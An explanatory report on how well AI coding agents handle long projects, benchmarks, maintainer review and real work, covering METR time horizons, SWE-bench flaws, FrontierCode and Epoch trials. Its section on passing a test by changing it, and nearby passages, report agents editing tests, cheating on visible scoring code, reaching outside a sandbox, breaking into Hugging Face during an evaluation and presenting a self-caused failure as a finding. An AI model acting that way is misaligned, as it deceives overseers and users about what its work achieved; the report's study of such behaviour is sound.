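Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried much bigger projects in early 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports two that would each take people an estimated 3 to 30 years of work. Greenblatt wrote a harness to manage the agents, let them work almost entirely on their own, and judged that they had completed 3 to 12 months of useful work on the projects.

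One project produced software that matched or nearly matched a large commercial product in some respects but had bugs and missing features in others. The second looked likely to produce something impressive but mostly worse than the best free alternative. The code quality was low, and these results don't show whether people could maintain it. Greenblatt spent one or two hours writing guidance beforehand, then had to remind the agents about priorities and tell them to continue when they stopped too early. That is very little supervision for a project lasting months, but the agents weren't quite working alone.

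These results deserve less weight than MirrorCode's. Greenblatt did not reveal what the projects were, so nobody else can inspect the software, and "months of useful work" is one experienced person's assessment. That assessment is more believable because Greenblatt also reported a much weaker result on a third task. The agents were asked to improve a piece of AI research that people had already optimised well, and their progress amounted to between a few days and a little over a week of work. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were poor at choosing which ideas to pursue.

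Greenblatt also cites a C compiler that Claude wrote with almost no human help. A compiler turns a programmer's code into instructions that a processor can run. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described the project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* in February 2026. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for about two weeks and wrote about 100,000 lines of code, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working version of the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

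Each agent claimed a job by writing a note in a shared folder. This worked well while there were many unrelated tests to fix, but when the agents tried to build Linux, all sixteen hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved the problem by using GCC, an established compiler, to build most of the Linux files and Claude's compiler to build a random selection of the rest. If the result didn't work, the fault had to be in the files Claude's compiler had built, so different agents could look for different bugs. Although the agents wrote the compiler, they relied on a person to split the Linux build into smaller problems that could be checked separately.

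The compiler had serious defects. It relied on GCC for a small part of the Linux start-up code, and its tools for assembling and linking programs were unreliable. The programs it produced ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke something that had worked before, which suggests that the project was near the limit of what Opus 4.6 could manage.

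### One long job or many short ones?

An agent can finish a large amount of work without finishing a large project. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task in METR's sense is hard to split, such as debugging a complicated system where each repair exposes a new fault.

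In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs about the security of 123 open-source software libraries. One set of proofs, for a library for RISC-V chips, shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, which testing can't guarantee. Sometimes Claude first had to repair bugs that would have made the theorem false.

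Proofs of this kind used to require years of expert labour. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years, as Anthropic notes in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. The 123 libraries were separate jobs, each with its own limited list of properties to prove, so verifying them doesn't amount to verifying 123 kernels. The achievement is mainly in scale and cost, and is little evidence of how long an agent can stay on course within a single project.

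Hobbyists have seen a similar change in decompilation, which means reconstructing source code from a finished program. Volunteer teams used to spend years on one commercial video game. By October 2026 individuals were doing it with AI, and the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work, as *404 Media* reported. A game is a large program, but people can often reconstruct it one function at a time and use a computer to compare each piece with the original, so a mistake in one function doesn't spoil the others.

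### Measuring projects in human hours

METR's time horizon is meant to put very different tasks on one scale. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. It does not measure how long the agent itself runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. For most tasks it hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For others it relies on an expert's estimate. It then runs the agent six times on each task, and reviewers look for attempts that passed by cheating. Finally it fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also explains. One way to write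 the curve is

odds of success = (h / t)ᵏ

where t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's 50% horizon and k controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are one to one, which is a 50% chance. METR chooses the h and k that best match the agent's actual successes and failures.

In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so the two horizons give k ≈ 0.53 and determine the rest of the curve.

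| Time a person needs | Predicted success of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 14 minutes | 90% |
| 1 hour 3 minutes | 80% |
| 14 hours 30 minutes | 50% |
| 160 hours (four working weeks) | 22% |

The last row extrapolates well beyond what METR could measure reliably, but the top rows show that the success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. For an agent's chance of success to rise from 50% to 90%, the task has to be about 64 times shorter. If a later agent had a 50% horizon of 160 hours and a curve of the same shape, its 90% horizon would be two and a half hours.

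### Why reliability falls so slowly with length

Long tasks give agents more chances to go wrong, but agents fail on short tasks much more often than a constant hourly risk of a fatal mistake would predict. Under a constant risk, an agent with a 50% horizon of 160 hours would have a 90% horizon of about 24 hours, because 0.5^(24/160) is roughly 0.9. METR's curve for Opus 4.6 implies a 90% horizon closer to two and a half hours.

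This seems to be because tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for AI. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Some fairly short tasks contain an obstacle the agent can't get past, while some long ones consist of steps it can do easily.

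This limits how much running an agent several times can make up for low reliability. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, four attempts would produce at least one success 94% of the time. In the GPT-5 case, a third of the tasks would fail on every attempt. If the agent succeeds half the time on the third with mixed results, four attempts would raise the share of tasks solved at least once from 50% to only about 65%.

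### The latest horizons and their error bars

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) gave OpenAI's o3 a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours at the end of 2025. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra puts Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, lower than the February estimate because METR had since corrected a mistake in its method.

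METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by *The Information*, reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That rate means about tenfold growth a year, compared with about 3.3 times for a doubling every seven months. In January, Cotra had expected the best horizon to be about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours.

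"About a week" is a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Small choices in the analysis also matter more for recent models. The correction described in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) cut their horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on those of earlier models.

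According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update adds much longer tasks. That should help, but the human times for the new tasks are estimates, as they were for gotree. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

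*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to see how much errors in the human times could matter. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. METR also ignores people's failed attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they are. Counting those attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore much better established than any single horizon, unless METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

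A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, then climbs steadily for longer tasks. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid early growth in time horizons may have come from models moving through the range where longer tasks were barely harder.

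### Longer horizons on easily checked work

METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, but many don't let the agent see how well it is doing as it works. Greenblatt estimated in March 2026 that 50% horizons were about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no new ideas. Twenty times Cotra's 12 hours is 240 hours, or six working weeks, which is within the estimate of 2 to 17 weeks for gotree. Greenblatt had previously expected a gap of only about four times, and thought one of well over a hundred was plausible. The main explanation for the gap is that an agent can write its own tests and keep correcting its work until they pass.

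The 20-fold figure is an informed guess. It compares METR's noisy horizons with projects that nobody timed humans doing, and Greenblatt's estimates of the horizon on easily checked work ranged from a month to several years. The same analysis put the 90% horizon much lower. For the end of 2026, Greenblatt predicted 50% horizons of years or even decades on these easily checked tasks, with 90% horizons of perhaps hours or days.

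Horizons seem to be shorter for ordinary work inside AI companies. Greenblatt thought that horizons on randomly chosen tasks there were two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a far larger gap using newer company data. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the METR horizons from models' scores on a different index, so the exact ratios are uncertain. METR itself would expect a gap in this direction, because its tasks are self-contained and well specified, and it found that agents did worse on messier ones.

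## Is code that passes its tests good code?

Most of the results so far depend on tests, which only check what a program does on certain inputs. People who maintain software also want code that they can understand and change later. When METR asked maintainers to review AI-written fixes that had passed a standard benchmark's tests, the maintainers would have rejected about half. The newest model in that study dates from September 2025. Later models write better code, but even the best ones score far lower on benchmarks that grade quality, use private code or require repeated changes to the same program.

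### What maintainers reject

In August 2025, METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, averaging 1.3 hours. One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a string by visible characters, so a family emoji, which a computer stores as several joined characters, has to count as one. The human author had written 26 tests for this function, but the agent never saw them.

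The agent's code passed all the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of its solutions and concluded that none could be merged into the project without further work. Four of the 15 had passed the human-written tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three broke the project's formatting or typing rules. One of the four also didn't do its main job correctly, which the human-written tests had failed to detect.

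METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a solution that had passed its tests, about a third of the time the whole task had originally taken. A solution that isn't ready to merge could therefore still save a programmer time. These are rough estimates from a handful of cases, and the researchers were not the projects' maintainers. Both projects also have unusually strict standards, and the harness was basic.

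METR (2026) followed this with a larger study using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. This time, four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, or proposed code changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The patches came from five models, the oldest of which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

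Maintainers can disagree about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, and METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. For example, a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 34/68, or 50%. On average, the models' test scores were 35 percentage points higher than their scores from maintainers before this adjustment and 24 points higher after it.

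Some of the rejections were about style, such as wordy code that ignored the project's conventions. Other patches broke something else or failed to fix the reported problem, so the tests had missed real bugs.

The study put the agents at a disadvantage by allowing them only one attempt each, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the patch. METR says it isn't claiming the agents were incapable of passing review. But it also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. METR found weak evidence that maintainer acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when it included only models that had been the best available at their release.

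### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

Each SWE-bench problem comes from a bug report or request that programmers have already dealt with. The model receives the report or request and the code from before the human fix. Its patch has to pass two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other set passes on the old code and should still pass if the patch hasn't broken anything those tests cover.

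The original benchmark dates from 2023. Some of its problems were impossible to solve from the description, so in 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of them and kept 500 for the Verified version. AI companies then used the Verified version as a standard measure of coding ability. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting results on it.

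OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. If all the other problems were fair, a model that solved every fair problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, so there was little room left to measure progress.

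Many of the faulty tests rejected correct answers. In one problem, the tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so an agent that fixes the bug but gives its function another name will fail. Another problem describes one bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two bugs that the human programmer fixed at the same time.

Some of the answers were also in the models' training data, a problem known as contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of these required a setting called `edit_only`, which wasn't in the problem description. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of human fixes from memory, and Gemini did so when given only the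 problem's ID.

Faulty tests make models look worse than they are and contamination makes them look better, but the errors don't reliably cancel out because a model's exposure to the answers depends on its training data.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. If the estimate is right, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. That is possible because some have tests so weak that an incomplete solution passes.

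Willison noticed that Claude Fable 5 had scored 80% on SWE-bench Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 64.6%, and suggested that the gap might explain when OpenAI chose to publish the audit. The timing may well have been convenient, but the audit seems solid. Five engineers reviewed each task that OpenAI's software had flagged, and "not broken" was not the most common verdict on any of them.

### Grading the code as a maintainer would

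FrontierCode is an attempt to measure whether a project would accept an agent's work. Its publisher, Cognition, makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task, according to Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*. The grading goes well beyond hidden tests:

- The agent's own tests have to fail on the original, faulty code. A test that passes there can't detect the bug.
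- The patch has to stay within limits on which files it changes and how much it adds.
- An AI model grades readability and design against criteria that the maintainer has written.

Maintainers mark some criteria as blockers, and a solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score depends on how many of the remaining criteria it meets, and some count more than others.

In one task, the agent had to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a program. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to the error output. Users would see the same text either way. But if somebody later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line would go there, and the rest would still appear on the screen. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution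 scored zero. A human reviewer would probably have asked for a small correction and then accepted the patch.

In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the highest score on FrontierCode's 50 hardest tasks, at just 13.4%. The newest version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, is harder. It has larger tasks from more projects, with 43% more blocking criteria, and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a bug report mentions one faulty piece of code and a similar piece nearby has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

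| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 points |

A solution can clear every blocker and still lose points for smaller faults, so at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's solutions cleared every blocker, and probably more did. Cognition's standard is stricter than ordinary practice in some respects. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the code that the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers kept finding cases that the original programmers had missed. METR's maintainers, who turned down about a third of the human patches, also applied a higher standard than their projects had.

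Cognition has a commercial interest in how people judge coding agents. Still, the two highest scores belong to models from other companies.

### Private code

Open-source projects are convenient for benchmarks, but models may have trained on them. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) instead uses private code that the company licensed from other businesses. One task is to repair a billing service that has stopped charging tax. Some businesses using it set their own tax rate, some get a rate for each buyer's address from an outside tax service, and some collect no tax. Certain customers are exempt regardless. If the tax service rejects an address, the agent's code must report the problem without stopping the invoice. The instructions describe what should happen, but the agent has to work out where and how to change the code.

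Specific Labs tested eight models in September 2026, each in its usual harness. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, with 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 33.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored lowest, with 16.2%.

The sample has only ten tasks. Each model attempted each task eight times, with Fable 5.1 succeeding in 31 of 80 runs and Astra in 27. Replacing one task that a model always fails with one that it always solves would raise its score by ten percentage points, so the ranking of the top two models means little. The finding that all eight models failed most of their attempts is more reliable, at least for these ten tasks.

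The same model did far better on another benchmark. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested Fable 5.1 that month on 21 tasks involving Ruby on Rails, a popular open-source framework for building websites, and it succeeded in 58 of 63 runs (92%). Familiar public software, simpler business rules or clearer instructions may explain some of the difference, but the two benchmarks differ in too many ways to tell.

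The Rails tests also show that a success rate can be a poor measure of code quality. In August, Ruby on Rails (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 made the wordiest changes of any model tested, 1.65 times the median for the same task. Yet it was the most successful model at the time, and none of the coding habits the testers tracked predicted a model's success rate.

### Building on its own code

Poor design may do no harm until somebody has to add a feature. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this by making agents extend their own programs. It has 36 problems, with 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool for searching Python files. Later stages add other programming languages, searches based on the structure of the code, and automatic corrections. An agent that builds Python's rules into every part of the tool will have a lot to rewrite. At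 each stage, the agent gets the new requirements and its existing code, but not the earlier conversation or the hidden tests.

The researchers measure two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. They calculate the weight of each function as

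weight = C × √L

where L is its number of lines and C is its cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of decisions in the code plus one. Erosion is the fraction of the total weight in functions where C is above 10.

Suppose a program has one large function with C = 20 and 100 lines, which gives it a weight of 200. It also has five small functions with C = 4 and 25 lines, each weighing 20. Erosion is 200/300, or 0.67. A new feature requires ten more decisions, and the code could pass the same tests whether the agent puts them in the large function or in new ones. If the agent adds them to the large function, which grows to C = 30 and 144 lines, its weight rises to 360 and erosion rises to 0.78. If the agent instead writes two new functions with C = 6 and 25 lines each, erosion falls to 0.56.

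Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts, and verbosity during 75.5%. Compared with 473 open-source Python projects, the agents' code was on average twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose. The human code also got worse over time, but less often and by smaller amounts. The comparison is approximate, because the human projects involved different problems and a different sequence of changes.

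No agent in the paper passed every test at every stage of even one problem. Newer models on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard do only slightly better. In the table, a stage counts as fully passed only if the program also passes the tests from all earlier stages.

| Model and effort setting | Stages fully passed | Stages passing core tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, high | 8.2% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
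| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 72.5% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |

GPT-6 Astra's code is half as verbose as GPT-5.5's but slightly more eroded. Opus 5.5 wrote much cleaner code at its higher effort setting but passed slightly fewer stages.

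Bad design explains only part of the low scores for fully passed stages. Agents also have to guess some unusual cases that the requirements leave out, and an uncorrected mistake at the second stage makes every later stage fail. The core tests cover only what the requirements mention or show, and the best models pass them about 70% of the time. So the newest agents can usually add the main feature, but they very rarely get every detail right while keeping everything else working.

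### Passing a test by changing it

Reward hacking means satisfying a check without doing what the check was meant to measure. Suppose a shop lets customers pay a $100 bill in three instalments. Its code divides 100 by three and rounds each payment to $33.33, so the shop receives only $99.99. A test catches this:

`assert sum(payments) == 100.00`

The right repair is to make the last payment $33.34. An agent could instead edit the test:

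`assert abs(sum(payments) - 100.00) < 0.02`

The test now accepts any total within two cents of $100, so it passes, but the shop still loses a cent on every sale. If the agent reports only that all tests pass, its report is true but misleading.

The same kind of edit can be legitimate. Computers store many decimals inexactly, so a program that adds 0.1 and 0.2 may get a number slightly different from 0.3. A scientific program should usually allow for that. A reviewer therefore has to know what a test was for before deciding whether relaxing it was cheating. Hidden tests solve part of this problem, because the agent can't edit the copy used for grading, but they don't help if the agent finds the answer elsewhere. In METR's 2025 study, the agent sometimes found the human solution on GitHub, and METR excluded those runs. FrontierCode 1.1 scores runs that made unfair use of the internet as zero,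 according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

How often agents cheat depends heavily on the opportunity. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on a set of AI research tasks where it could see the scoring code. On a broader set of tasks, where it usually couldn't, it cheated in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%).

Anthropic has measured a related behaviour in 2026 models using a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off area in which an agent is supposed to stay. Help Net Security reported in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. These figures do not measure how often the models tamper with tests in everyday programming. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI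 models, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored.

### Do agents make programmers faster?

In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked through 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

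The 18 tasks in METR's August 2025 study came from this trial. The slowdown was surprising because models at the time could solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. METR suggests that the gap between passing tests and satisfying a maintainer makes the slowdown slightly less surprising, since developers had to bring the AI's code up to their projects' standards. The result is evidence about early 2025 tools used by people who already knew the code, not about current agents.

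METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers returning from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

By then, many developers didn't want to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. If those were the tasks where AI helps most, the trial missed much of the benefit. Time also became harder to measure, because developers could work on something else while several agents ran. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but considered its data weak evidence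 for the size of the change and decided to redesign the experiment.

### Can better tests, reviewers and models close the gap?

Most of these failures look fixable. An agent that omits documentation can add it when asked, and METR expected better prompting to solve many of the problems maintainers found in its study. The strongest evidence comes from newer models. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored about 30% on FrontierCode's hardest tasks, up from around 10% for the previous Opus model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports further improvements in coding, but none of the coding benchmark results above include that model.

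Some evidence also suggests that agents can review code well. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, human engineers agreed with its agents about the type of fault in 74% of cases. An agent checking FrontierCode's tasks found a security flaw in code that a project had already accepted. A person confirmed the flaw, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers. These cases show that agents can find faults that people have missed, but neither measures how many more patches maintainers would accept if a second agent reviewed each one first.

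Better tests can let a machine check some matters of judgment, as FrontierCode does by limiting the size of a patch. But its developers spent more than 40 hours on each task. That much work makes sense for a benchmark that will grade many models, but not for a repair that takes an hour. Many of a project's standards will therefore stay unwritten unless agents can infer them from the existing code.

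Asking agents for better code has had limited success. Orlanski and colleagues found that instructions about quality made the agents' first versions cleaner, but the quality then declined just as fast as it did without them. The instructions also raised costs by about 12% and slightly lowered the share of correct solutions.

Code quality might matter less if agents rather than people maintain the software. METR considered this in 2025, noting that AI systems have more memorised knowledge and type faster than people, but thought it unlikely because good documentation and tests become more useful as a project grows. In SlopCodeBench, only agents worked on the code, and their average cost per stage still more than doubled between the first stage and the last. Larger programs cost more to extend anyway, so it isn't clear how much of that increase came from bad code.

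## How do the same models do on work that people judge?

The same models do much worse on this work than on contests and test suites, although the best of them are improving quickly. In October 2025, the best AI agent matched a professional on 2.5% of a large set of real freelance projects. By November 2026, the best score was 41.3%. That same month, Epoch AI reported how six leading models did on tasks from its own daily work. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. Some of these failures come from poor judgment and others from clumsy use of ordinary software. Some of the tests may also demand more than most people manage at the first attempt.

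### Epoch AI tries to automate its own jobs

*How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a small trial by Anson Ho, an Epoch researcher. Early in the year, Ho gave AI agents three tasks, and they failed all three. Claude Code rebuilt the web page for an economic model with more than forty parameters, but many of the rebuilt version's predictions were far from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article about a forecasting survey but left out some of the survey's questions. After about forty comments from Ho over two rounds, the article still had so many small errors that Ho preferred to start again. Asked to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas got the main text onto one of them but made up the footnotes.

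In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported a larger version. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

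Epoch graded the results by hand against a rubric that lists the requirements an employee's work has to meet. A model's score is the share of those requirements it met, and 100% means Epoch would be content to let AI do the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, 65%.

A score of 65% at Epoch meant that somebody would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision, because one unmet requirement can spoil the rest. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and had to set a token budget, which limits how much text a model can produce. It set the budget so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer, then presented those missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. The low budget had caused the missing answers, so an editor who trusted the write-up would have published something false.

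A chart with no errors can still be hard to read. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked it to design a graphic. Fable included so much information that the graphic was hard to understand, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart.

The score also doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing these jobs, because the models may have met mostly the easier requirements. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments somebody could run. Even when a draft is mostly good, a person has to spend time finding its faults before fixing them.

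Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, from the study because AI had become good enough at it. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping one task barely affects the average, but repeatedly dropping tasks that AI has mastered will make progress look slower than it is.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported the November results, which came from newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, a large gap for two models that roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. If the October and November scores are comparable, Anthropic's Fable models gained 17 points in about a month and OpenAI's Astra models gained none.

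Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch would expect of a contractor, but not as well as it would expect of an employee. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and fail to recognise which findings mattered most. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which helps explain why they didn't revise it.

Epoch's tasks are few and come from one organisation with demanding editors. The graders work there too and might be strict because its jobs are in question, although they were willing to hand over the basic charts. The study's detailed descriptions of failures are more useful than its averages.

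### From 2.5% to 41.3% of freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) covers a much wider range of work, including architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, developed it with the company Scale AI. It has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth an average of $600 each, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

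Each project comes with the client's brief, any supporting files and a paid professional's finished work. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and consider whether a paying client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's. A tie counts the same as a win, so the rate can't show whether an agent is superhuman at any of this work.

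| Date of results | Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1%, later 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | About 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, high effort | 41.3% |

The first models tested from the large AI companies did even worse than Manus, an agent from a startup. *Beyond the Hype*, from the United Nations University, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.1% and GPT-5 scored 1.7%.

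Fable 5 has two scores because the US government restricted access to it when evaluators had results for only 218 of the 240 projects. The first score, 16.1%, was based on those 218. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%, still well ahead of Opus 4.8. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%, or 38 of all 240.

The November scores appear in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the highest score, Fable 5.2's, comes from the company that sells the model. If that score covers the full set of projects, Fable 5.2 matched or beat the professional on about 99 of them, compared with six for Manus a year earlier.

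### Better models or better equipment?

The July agents had newer models and better equipment, so the increase from 2.5% doesn't only measure how much the models improved. The Center for AI Safety ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, and added a tool that let them see a screen, click and type. Each agent worked on a Linux computer with more than 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D modeling and Kdenlive for video. The agents had up to 24 hours per project and could use a powerful GPU when the task needed one.

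The Center also added a second agent to act as a demanding client. This critic opened the files, took screenshots and compared the work with the brief. The first agent then revised its work until the critic accepted it or the money ran out. The Center says this improved results because agents overrate their own work and seldom check it for faults.

Opus 4.6 ran in a different harness, Claude Cowork, so its 4.2% can't be compared directly with Opus 4.8's 8.3%. Rerunning Opus 4.6 with the July setup would show how much of the increase came from the model.

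Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 can be compared more fairly because both used the July setup. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50, but Fable 5 also costs more per token, and the Center chose budgets that would let most projects finish. Most of Fable 5's lead therefore probably came from the model itself. Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5 in November probably also came mostly from the model, though some of it may have come from Fable 5.2's high effort setting, which lets a model reason more before it answers.

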